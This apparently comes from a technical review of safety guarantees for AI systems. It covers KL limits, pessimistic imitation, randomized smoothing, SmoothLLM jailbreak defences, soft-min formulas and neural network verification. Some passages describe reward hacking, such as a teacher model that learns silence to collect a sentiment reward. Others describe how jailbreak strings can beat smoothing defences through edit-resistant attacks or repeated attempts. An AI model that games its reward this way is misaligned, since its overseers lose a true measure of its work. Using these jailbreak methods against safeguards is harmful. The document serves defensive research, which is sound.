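Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. The result depends on independence, which they say real reward models seem to violate. In their counterexample, the reward is correct on average for outputs of every quality, but it is noisy for mediocre outputs and exact for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for extreme scores then selects mediocre outputs, because only noise produces such scores easily.

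They also measured two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for adversarial text found a high-scoring string so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase divergence from the trusted policy by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the test covers the scores, not their errors, and 16,000 samples of chat text provide little evidence about events that happen once in a billion.

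A bounded reward prevents this kind of exploitation but can introduce a different error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Imitating the trusted person

Usually the trusted policy is a person's, and nobody has a formula for it, so developers train a model to predict what the person would do and limit the system's divergence from that model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this limit is weaker than one on divergence from the person's own policy. A careful predictor assigns some probability to actions the person would never take, because its data do not rule them out. Suppose the system is certain to take such an action, and the model assigns it a probability of 1 in a million. The system's divergence from the person's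 policy is then infinite, but its divergence from the model can be as low as 13.8 nats.

Their theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter ones more weight. Take any reward function and any event that has never happened before. Once the event occurs, some policy earns nearly the highest reward the agent could expect, at a divergence from the predictor, in nats, of at most about

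0.69 × (K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes each item, the target is how close to the maximum the policy must get, and *d* is a constant. The proof considers the hypothesis that the person behaves as usual until the event and then maximises the reward. Observations before the event fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the truth, so the predictor cannot rule it out. If describing the hypothesis takes 20 extra bits, it keeps about a millionth of the weight, and a policy that acts on it diverges from the predictor by at most 13.9 nats.

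The bound does not grow with the length of the run. An agent can imitate the person until something new happens, then switch to different behavior. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events keep occurring. However, the theorem does not give a numerical value for a real model. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, which an assessor cannot use to judge a budget of 20 nats.

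Their experiment supports part of the argument. A language model played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Mixtral, an open language model, was the base model for the KL limit and also played the student. When the limit was 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment scorer rated this as neutral, which reliably gave the teacher a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of the 20 nats on the first few silences, and after that the base model itself predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently.

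Another language model rated the base model's conversations above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. Doubling the conversation's length while keeping the total budget at 20 nats made silence more frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this. If they are right, the divergence from real teachers is above 10 nats. They acknowledge that maximising the reward was not what made silence simple, so the experiment does not confirm that step of the theory.

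Their alternative reuses the cautious set of theories from the Bayesian harm bound. For each action, the pessimistic imitator takes the lowest probability that any theory in the set assigns. If one theory gives two actions 60% and 40%, and another gives them 30% and 70%, the imitator assigns 30% and 40%. The missing 30% becomes a request for help. As long as the set contains the true theory of the person, the imitator never overstates the probability of any action, and so

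KL(system‖person) ≤ KL(system‖pessimistic imitator)

A limit on the right-hand side is then a sound substitute for the same limit on the left.

This approach requires supervision. If the underlying imitation learner runs forever, the cubes of its probabilities of asking for help at each step have a finite sum. Requests therefore become rare but may never stop. For example, a probability of 1/t⁰·⁴ at step *t* meets this condition and produces about 420 requests in the first 10,000 steps and 6,600 in the first million. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might help, but they hesitate to recommend one where errors could be catastrophic.

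### Replies and alternatives

In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the method works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can judge unfamiliar outcomes better than unfamiliar behaviour, so they would reward a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. These are fair objections to the method's usefulness, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it could limit superhuman performance, but they don't weaken the safety result. A third commenter suggested penalising divergence at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would also have to look normal. A teacher who never speaks would probably fail that test, but nobody in the discussion had tried the approach.

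*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same problem for developers. If the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty limits performance and a weak one lets the system exploit errors in the reward, so the paper focuses on correcting the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) drops the KL penalty and trains the reward model to avoid overestimates. It reports that policies can then be safely optimised against this model, and that this allows good policies that a KL penalty would have excluded. A guarantee for such a system would depend on the reward model's worst overestimate, which is as hard to bound as the worst error of a learned cost.

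*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) limits the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence is the previous section's coverage coefficient C, measured against the reference policy, minus 1, and it penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, a chi-squared limit of 100 over whole runs keeps its chance under the new policy to about 1% or less, while allowing up to 4.6 nats of KL divergence in harmless directions. A KL limit would have to be 0.08 nats to give the same protection. The paper's method compares how often the two policies take each action in each state rather than comparing whole runs, so it limits how often harmful actions occur but does not directly bound the chance that one ever happens.

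### When closeness is enough

Keeping a system close to a reference policy limits harm only if the reference is safe enough and the constraint covers the whole deployment. The operator who accepts a 1% chance of failure over 10,000 steps can use a whole-run quantiliser with q = 0.1 if the reference fails in at most 0.1% of full-length runs. With the same reference, a KL limit would have to be about 0.014 nats for the entire run, which leaves very little room to improve on the reference.

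Showing that the reference meets the 0.1% figure takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, ten times as many as testing the finished system directly against the 1% limit. Relying on the reference is therefore useful mainly when it already has a long record, or when testing the finished system could itself do irreversible damage. The record must also come from the same policy that the system's divergence is measured from. Thirty years of safe work by human operators can support a limit on how far a system diverges from those operators, but if the limit uses a model trained to imitate them, that model needs its own evidence, especially in situations the operators never faced.

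## Smoothed models and smoothed formulas

Smoothing, like imitation, produces a different system from the original, so evidence about one does not apply to the other. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with its majority answer over many noisy copies of the input, and the certificate applies to this replacement. Developers also smooth formulas by replacing the minimum or maximum in a safety requirement with a differentiable version that a training algorithm can follow. An assessor needs to know the direction and size of the smoothed version's error.

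### The majority answer over noisy copies

An image classifier may label a photograph correctly and then get it wrong after a change too small to see. Proving that no such change exists is very hard for a large network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this difficulty by building a new, smoothed classifier from the original one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to every value in the image, runs the original classifier, and repeats this with fresh noise. It returns the class that comes up most often.

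If the top class comes up with probability *p*, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when *p* is 90% and 1.16 when *p* is 99%. (If the runner-up's probability is also known, Φ⁻¹(p) becomes half the difference between the two classes' values, which can give a larger radius.)

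In the proof, moving the input by a distance δ also moves its cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so a class that dominates the old one must still cover much of the new one. In the worst case, the original classifier's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the move, and the top class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which reaches one half when δ = R. Because the original classifier could have this boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from *p* alone. The theorem assumes nothing else about the original classifier, so it applies to networks of any size.

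The exact value of *p* is unknown, so the certification procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower confidence bound on *p*. If the bound is above one half, it returns the class and a radius; otherwise it abstains. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter limit the chance of returning a radius that is too large to at most 0.1%.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on *p* is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. Even a classifier that gives the same answer to every input cannot get a larger certificate, although its true radius is infinite. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 4.35σ. More noise also raises the limit, but it makes images harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs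 in 1,000 classes, accuracy without any attack fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original may still be wrong after tiny changes to the input. A supplier might be tempted to certify the smoothed version but deploy the original, because smoothing is slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019.

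A deployed smoothed classifier only approximates the one in the theorem, because it votes over a limited number of copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. The prediction procedure abstains unless one answer wins by a wide margin, which limits the chance of returning anything other than the true majority answer to 0.1%. But an attacker can make it abstain with a change inside the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, the radius is 1.16, yet a change of size 1 could lower *p* to 63%. With 100 copies, the procedure would then abstain about 78% of the time, so an operator needs a safe way to handle abstentions.

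A certified answer can also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, whether or not the present class is correct. If an attacker has already altered an input, the classifier may certify the wrong answer. Researchers avoid this problem by counting only test images whose true class is known, but nobody has that information in deployment. Cullen and colleagues worry that certificates give users a false sense of security. They add that certificates can help attackers search, so only trusted people should see them. Most of this criticism is about how suppliers present certificates, and none of it refutes the theorem.

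The changes a certificate covers also depend on how distance is measured. A radius of 1 covers changing a single value from 0 to 255, or a thousand values by 8 levels each. But raising every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one level, which nobody would notice, moves the image by 1.52, outside the certificate. An assessor can divide the radius by the square root of the number of values to get a limit on the change to each value. For an image of this size, a radius of 1 gives a limit of 0.66 of a level. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image.

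Finally, a certificate may be false, meaning that its radius is too large. At an error rate of 0.001, a million certificates could include about a thousand false ones. Reducing the error rate to 1 in 100 million keeps the chance of any false certificate among the million to at most 1%, by the union bound, and lowers the maximum radius only from 3.81σ to 3.56σ. This calculation assumes exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding errors can also produce false certificates.

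### Certified performance in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Much of the recent improvement in certified accuracy comes from removing the noise before classifying. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The cleaned copy often differs from the original image, so they look for the noise that produces the most confusing cleaned copies and train the classifier on those copies.

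The main alternative to smoothing limits the network's Lipschitz constant, K, so that changing the input by a distance δ changes the output by at most Kδ. If a two-class network answers according to the sign of a score f(x), its answer is then guaranteed not to change within a radius of |f(x)|/K. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs, which produce a certificate from a single run of the network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales the approach to two billion parameters, using only layers that never increase the distance between two inputs.

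| Radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Smoothing with a denoiser, 2025 | Lipschitz network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | not reported |
| 1 | 37% | 64% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 29% | not reported |

All the figures are for ImageNet. Smoothing has improved a great deal since 2019, but even the best result leaves more than a third of images misclassified or uncertified at a radius of 1. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the true value of their 64% figure could plausibly be from 54% to 73%, and they beat the previous method at that radius by five images. The Lipschitz network does much worse at a radius of 1 and reaches 41% at a radius of 0.14, but its certificate covers the deployed network itself and cannot be false because of an unlucky random sample.

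Other recent work aims for speed. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based methods, which remain more accurate on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81% certified accuracy on small images at a radius of 3, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, compared with 29% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The method calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. Without a bound on the approximation error, the certificate applies to the approximation rather than the network, so an assessor should ask for that bound.

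The average certified radius, a common summary in which wrong answers count as zero, can also mislead assessors. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can make this average as large as one likes by increasing the noise level σ. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on half of a balanced two-class test, and with 100,000 noisy copies of each input its average certified radius is 1.9σ. Difficult inputs may matter most for a safety filter, and Sun and colleagues also found that training methods that raise the average consistently make the classifier less robust on them.

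### Random edits to prompts

Adding Gaussian noise to a sentence makes no sense, because text consists of discrete characters. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason image certificates do not carry over to language models, and proposes randomly removing parts of the input instead. An earlier adaptation, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), uses random edits to defend against jailbreaks that add a carefully chosen string of characters to a harmful request. Such strings tend to stop working when a few of their characters change.

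SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. An automatic judge labels each response as harmful or harmless, and the system returns a response that agrees with the majority. If *a* is the chance that a single edited copy defeats the attack, the chance that the whole defence works is

Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

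where the sum covers every *t* from N/2 to N and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of N.

To calculate *a*, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails if at least *k* characters of the added string change, and succeeds otherwise. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100, and the defence edits 24 characters at random. On average, 10 of the edits fall in the added string, and at least six do so about 98% of the time. If *k* is 6 and the defence uses ten copies, the formula gives the attack a success probability of a few in 100 million.

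The defence worked well in tests on the attacks it was designed for. One attack succeeded 98% of the time against the open model Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, and SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. Against an attack that rewords the request in ordinary language, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The edits also made the models less useful. With 5% of characters edited and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

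### A certificate for attacks that survive some edits

Robey and colleagues call their assumption about *k* a simplifying one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, with two types of attack, and concluded that it rarely holds. As the number of edits to the attacker's text rises, the success rate falls gradually and then levels off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted these curves:

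- scattered edits: 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013
- edits to one continuous stretch: 0.165e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

On these curves, the attack works at least 1.3% of the time with scattered edits and at least 4.3% with continuous ones, no matter how many characters the operator changes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once *k* or more of its characters have changed. This multiplies the old lower bound on *a* by 1 − ε. In their worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and sets ε to 5%. The curve for scattered edits falls below 5% at *k* = 5.5, so *k* is 6, and they recommend ten copies. With the prompt lengths above, *a* is at least 93%, and the attack's chance of beating the vote is about 2 in 100,000. That is several hundred times the figure under the old assumption. (Two copies would already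 meet the 95% target, because a tie counts as a success for the defence.)

The old assumption is conservative about copies with fewer than *k* changes, where it assumes that the attack always works, but optimistic about copies with *k* or more changes, where it assumes that the attack never works. The paper's description of the assumption as overly conservative is therefore only half right.

The revised figure can still be far too low because of how ε is estimated. The theorem requires a limit on each attack's chance of surviving the edits, but the fitted curves average over many attacks. If every attack survives 5% of the time, voting over ten copies almost eliminates the risk. If instead one attack in 20 survives all edits and the others survive none, the average is the same, but voting can't stop that one attack, so 5% of attacks succeed however many copies the defence uses. An assessor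 should ask for the survival rate of the worst attacks as well as the average.

The probability also applies to a single attempt. The defence draws new random edits each time an attacker resubmits an attack, so an attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt is more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. A guarantee for a service needs a limit on the number of attempts, or a much smaller chance per attempt.

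The judge that labels the responses is another learned measure of harm, so a harmful response that it misses counts as a success for the defence. Robey and colleagues report the opposite mistake, in which judges labelled confused but harmless replies as jailbreaks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured only two 7-billion-parameter models, so an operator with a newer model would have to measure *k* and ε again. Their certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

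Certificates of this kind depend on assumptions about where the attack sits in the prompt and how easily edits break it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes that when an attack does not fit these assumptions, the certificate no longer applies and the system is only as safe as the underlying model. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to the whole family of smoothing defences and adds a second stage that tries to repair the edited prompt. A wider theorem is useful, but the assessor still needs measurements of how the edits affect real attacks.

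### Soft minimum and maximum

Smoothing a formula raises a simpler question, because the error has an exact limit. As in reachability analysis, let *g* be the safety margin at each step, so that a run is safe if its smallest margin is positive. The minimum depends only on the worst step, so it gives a training algorithm no information about the others, and its slope jumps whenever a different step becomes the worst. The usual smooth replacement is the log-sum-exp form

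−(1/k) ln Σ e^(−k g)

where the sum covers all *n* steps and *k* now sets the sharpness. The largest term in the sum comes from the worst step. The sum is at least as large as that term and at most *n* times as large, so the soft minimum is never above the true minimum and never more than ln(n)/k below it. For 1,000 steps and *k* = 10, the greatest possible error is 0.69.

This version never exceeds the true minimum, so if it is positive, the true minimum is too, which makes the simplification sound. Two other common versions are also never off by more than ln(n)/k, but they can overestimate the true minimum. The log-mean-exp form divides the sum by *n* before taking the logarithm. The weighted average gives the worst margins much more weight. The table assumes that higher values are safer.

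| Version | Used for a minimum | Used for a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | never too high: safe | never too low: unsafe |
| Log-mean-exp | never too low: unsafe | never too high: safe |
| Weighted average | never too low: unsafe | never too high: safe |

Suppose 999 steps have a margin of 0.5 and one step fails with a margin of −0.1. With *k* = 10, log-sum-exp gives −0.22 and correctly rejects the run. The weighted average gives 0.33 and log-mean-exp gives 0.47, so both wrongly accept it. However, log-sum-exp also rejects some safe runs. If all 1,000 steps have a margin of 0.5, it gives −0.19.

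An assessor also has to check what the numbers measure and in what units. If they measure danger instead of safety, the worst step has the highest value, and log-sum-exp is the safe choice for approximating the maximum. The error is in the same units as the margin, so 0.69 could mean 0.69 metres or 0.69 centimetres, and a value of *k* means little without the units.

The same approach works for a cost that is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one. A common replacement is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(kg)), which equals one half at the edge of the safe region, so a step just beyond the edge has a cost of about one half instead of 1. Since every unsafe step has a smoothed cost of at least one half, a 1% limit on the expected smoothed cost guarantees only that the probability of an unsafe step is at most 2%. Doubling the smoothed cost or halving the limit makes the simplification sound.

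### Temporal logic over many steps

Temporal logic can also give a run a numerical score, usually called its robustness, instead of a yes or no. "Always" and "and" become minimums, while "eventually" and "or" become maximums. A positive score means the run meets the requirement, and a higher score means it meets it by a wider margin. Replacing each minimum and maximum with a smooth approximation makes the score differentiable.

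The possible error grows only logarithmically with the number of time steps. With *k* = 10, it is 0.46 for 100 steps, 0.69 for 1,000 and 0.92 for 10,000. Recording the margin twice as often can lower the log-sum-exp score by 0.07, even if the robot behaves the same way. A supplier who changes the sampling rate should therefore recalculate the error.

When a requirement has several layers, smoothing each layer adds its own error. Suppose a robot must return to its charger within 50 steps of each of 10,000 moments. The score is the minimum of 10,000 values, each the maximum of 50 others. If a supplier smooths both with log-sum-exp at *k* = 10, the smoothed score can be up to 0.92 too low because of the minimum, or up to 0.39 too high because of the maximum. A positive smoothed score therefore guarantees only that the true score is above −0.39.

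The assessor can fix this by accepting only smoothed scores above 0.39. Or the supplier can use log-sum-exp for the minimums and weighted averages for the maximums, which never gives too high a score, however many layers the requirement has. The supplier first has to rewrite the requirement so that "not" applies only to individual measurements, because negating a score that is never too high produces one that is never too low.

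A larger *k* reduces the error but brings back the original problem, that the algorithm learns almost entirely from a single step. Keeping the error below 0.01 over 10,000 steps requires a *k* of about 921. At that value, a step whose margin is 0.01 above the worst has one ten-thousandth of the worst step's influence on training.

Compromise is unnecessary when judging a finished system, because a computer can find the exact minimum of 10,000 margins almost instantly and a test doesn't need a slope. A supplier can train with whatever soft version works best and then report the exact score. If a safety report gives only smoothed scores, the assessor should ask for the recorded margins.

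### Smoothed barrier functions

If a controller uses the smoothed function while it operates, an exact calculation after the run is not enough. Barrier functions are the main example. A robot moving among several obstacles has a function *h* for each obstacle, which is positive when the robot is clear of it. The minimum of these functions is a single function for the whole scene, but the controller needs its derivative, which is undefined at corners. Designers therefore use a soft minimum.

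With log-sum-exp, the region where the combined function is positive lies inside the true safe region, so staying in it is enough to stay safe, but it excludes some safe space. Halfway between two walls, with *k* = 10 and distances in metres, the soft minimum is 7 centimetres below the true distance. The controller would keep the robot out of a gap narrower than 14 centimetres, even if the robot could fit through. With 20 equally close obstacles, the soft minimum is 30 centimetres below the true distance.

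Smoothing a maximum with log-sum-exp is more dangerous because it can make an unsafe state count as safe. Suppose a robot is allowed in either of two rooms separated by a forbidden strip 10 centimetres wide. In the middle of the strip, the robot is 5 centimetres outside each room, so both functions equal −0.05, and so does their maximum. Log-sum-exp with *k* = 10 gives +0.02, so the controller treats the middle of the strip as safe.

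A smaller safe region also does not guarantee that the controller can stay inside it. A car may keep its distance from the vehicle ahead by braking and from the vehicle behind by accelerating, but it can't do both at once. Each function can therefore satisfy its own barrier condition even when the smoothed function that combines them does not. The supplier has to prove the condition for the smoothed function, using the forces the real motors and brakes can produce.

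## Relaxed constraints and approximate verification

A supplier who cannot check a safety requirement exactly can make the check easier in two ways. One is to check a larger set of behaviours than the system can produce. This is sound, because if nothing in the larger set breaks the requirement, the system cannot break it either. The other is to loosen the requirement, which is unsound because a system can pass the looser version and fail the original.

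Researchers call both of these relaxation, so an assessor has to find out what the supplier relaxed. Paternain and colleagues, for example, use the word for their constraint on average time spent safe. Until they tighten that constraint, meeting it is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

### Bounding what a network can output

A neural network verifier tries to show that no input in a given set produces an output in an unsafe set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponentially long. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning they never approve an unsafe network but may fail to approve a safe one.

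Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network feeds the same number x into two such units and subtracts one result from the other:

relu(x) − relu(x)

The output is always 0. The simplest verification method, interval bounds, calculates a range for each unit and combines the ranges. For x between −1 and 1, each unit returns a value between 0 and 1. The method does not account for both units receiving the same x, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for their difference. That range is correct but too wide to prove even that the output stays below 0.5.

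Convex relaxation keeps some of that record. A ReLU unit's output, plotted against its input x, follows a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the smallest convex region that contains this line is the triangle with those corners. The verifier allows each unit any input-output pair in the triangle, but requires both units to have the same x. The difference between the outputs is then largest at x = 0, where one could be 0.5 and the other 0, so its range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5.

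Many verifiers use zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a centre plus a list of directions, with free movement along each direction up to a fixed distance. In the example, each output becomes x/2 + 1/4 + e/4, where e lies between −1 and 1 and each unit has its own e. Subtracting one output from the other cancels the x terms, but the e terms remain, so the difference again ranges from −0.5 to 0.5.

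No method that encloses each unit separately in a convex region can do better here, because the triangle is the smallest such region. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A verifier can get past it by considering several units together or by splitting the problem into cases. Splitting at x = 0 solves the example, since both units return 0 on one side and x on the other. But a network with 50 units that could each be on or off has up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion.

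Bounds also tend to get looser as networks get deeper. A crude way to bound a network's sensitivity is to multiply together the maximum amplification of each layer. For the deep image classifiers that Voráček and Hein considered, this product is between about 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰. Even at the low end, the bound allows a change of one part in 100 million in the input to change the output by 10²², so it is sound but too loose for any assessor to use.

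### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Developers of these tools compete every year on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. It settled 94% of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182 with counterexamples. These are some of its results:

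| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

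Verifying the collision-advisory networks has become much faster. When researchers first verified them, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties within a limit of about two minutes per property.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every problem for a network of 138 million parameters but only 62% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the problems for the large network allow only one pixel to change. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the organisers of the transformer test had removed the easy problems. A supplier who cites the size of a verified network should therefore also give the size of the input region and the type of network.

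Unfinished checks can make a network look less robust than it is. In a separate test of six image classifiers trained for certification, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of 60,000 checks within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. For one pair of networks, the wider version had a certified accuracy of 60% and the narrower version 66%. If every unfinished check had succeeded, the wider version would have reached 75% and the narrower 73%, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two.

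Verifiers also contain bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. They can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so these counts may be too low. One lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. That could be real progress, but few or none of these problems have known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" could also have achieved the same result. ACT had ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples elsewhere.

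The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers' long-term aim is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor would then no longer have to trust the verifier's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The shares of problems solved also reflect expert tuning, because developers chose the settings for their own tools in both this competition and the previous one, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A deliberately simple tool in the 2026 competition settled 46% of the problems, which may be closer to what a non-specialist would achieve on a new network.

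### Robustness is not the absence of harm

Most of these properties are local, meaning that they cover small changes around chosen inputs. For the transformers, the verifier must show that a particular image's classification stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1 part in 255. A proof for 200 images leaves every other image unchecked. Proving that an answer stays the same also doesn't show that acting on it is safe. The policy "always proceed" is perfectly robust because it gives the same answer to every input, but it still has a 63% chance of irreversible failure over 10,000 steps.

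The sentence filters are closer to what a chatbot operator would want. They detect users who ask whether they are talking to a machine or ask for medical advice. The test's designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to convert each version to a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier then checks whether the filter classifies every point in the box correctly.

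The box is an outer approximation of the rewordings the designers collected, but a user's new phrasing may fall outside it, so a proof does not cover every way of asking the question. Many points inside the box probably correspond to no sentence at all, so the 662 refutations do not show 662 ways to fool the filter. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

Larger claims about language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that if the permitted inputs are all texts up to a given length, then in the worst case a sound verifier that can only query the model needs a number of queries proportional to the number of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. The practical alternative is to restrict the inputs to a set with a simple formal description. *Certified Mechanistic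 Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but these bounds apply to attention in its first two layers, not to the text it writes.

Verification comes closest to proving a real safety property in small control systems. The safety certificates in the table cover a whole bounded state space of two to six variables and prove that the system satisfies its constraints and never leaves the safe region. The proof includes a model of how the system moves, so the remaining question is whether that model is accurate.

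### Penalties and slack

Enlarging the set of behaviours makes a check stricter. Penalties work the other way, because they turn a requirement into a price. Instead of forbidding a catastrophe, training maximises

reward − λ × (probability of catastrophe)

where λ is the penalty. The system accepts a risk *p* whenever the gain exceeds λp. A penalty of 1,000 sounds severe, but it makes a one-in-a-million catastrophe worth accepting for any gain above 0.001. As with the finite penalty in *Sauté RL*, some risk is always small enough to be worth taking.

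Choosing the penalty is also difficult. Paternain and colleagues observe that it has no simple relation to the probability of staying safe, and that a large penalty can produce a system that is safe only because it never does its task. Both problems appear in the running example. If each attempt to proceed earns a reward of 1, the best policy is to proceed at every step, with the full 63% risk, for any penalty below 10,000, and to wait forever for any penalty above that. An operator who wants some work done at a 1% risk cannot get it by adjusting the penalty.

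Slack variables loosen a requirement by an adjustable amount. The limit "cost ≤ d" becomes "cost ≤ d + s", where the slack *s* is at least 0 and using it adds a penalty to the objective. Engineers often do this so that a planner still returns a plan when no plan meets every limit.

The form of the penalty on slack affects whether a system breaks a limit it could have met. Suppose a robot must stay a metre away from people, each metre closer would save it 2 units of effort, and the slack s is how many metres too close it comes. If the penalty is 100s², the robot always comes 1 centimetre too close, because the penalty for a very small slack is less than the effort saved. If the penalty is 3s, it exceeds the effort saved for any amount of slack, so the robot uses none unless it has to. In either case, an assessor should ask for the largest slack the system used, since a report that it found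 a plan at every step doesn't show that it met the limits.

The word "slack" can also refer to a term that tightens a constraint. Paternain and colleagues add their slack to the required level of safety, so an assessor needs to check the sign of the slack.

### What a zero duality gap promises

Instead of fixing the penalty by hand, many algorithms adjust it during training. They raise it when the system exceeds the limit and lower it when the system is within the limit. Mathematicians call a penalty used this way a Lagrange multiplier. For the agent with a 1% limit on failure, training maximises

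expected attempts − λ × (probability of failure − 0.01)

For any λ, the maximum of this expression is at least as high as the best reward within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this maximum, and the duality gap is the difference between the minimized value and the best reward within the limit.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for their averaged constraints if rewards are bounded, the policy can be any rule, and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. This is a strong result because the original problem, unlike the dual, is not convex. With no gap, searching over penalties gives the correct value for the best achievable reward.

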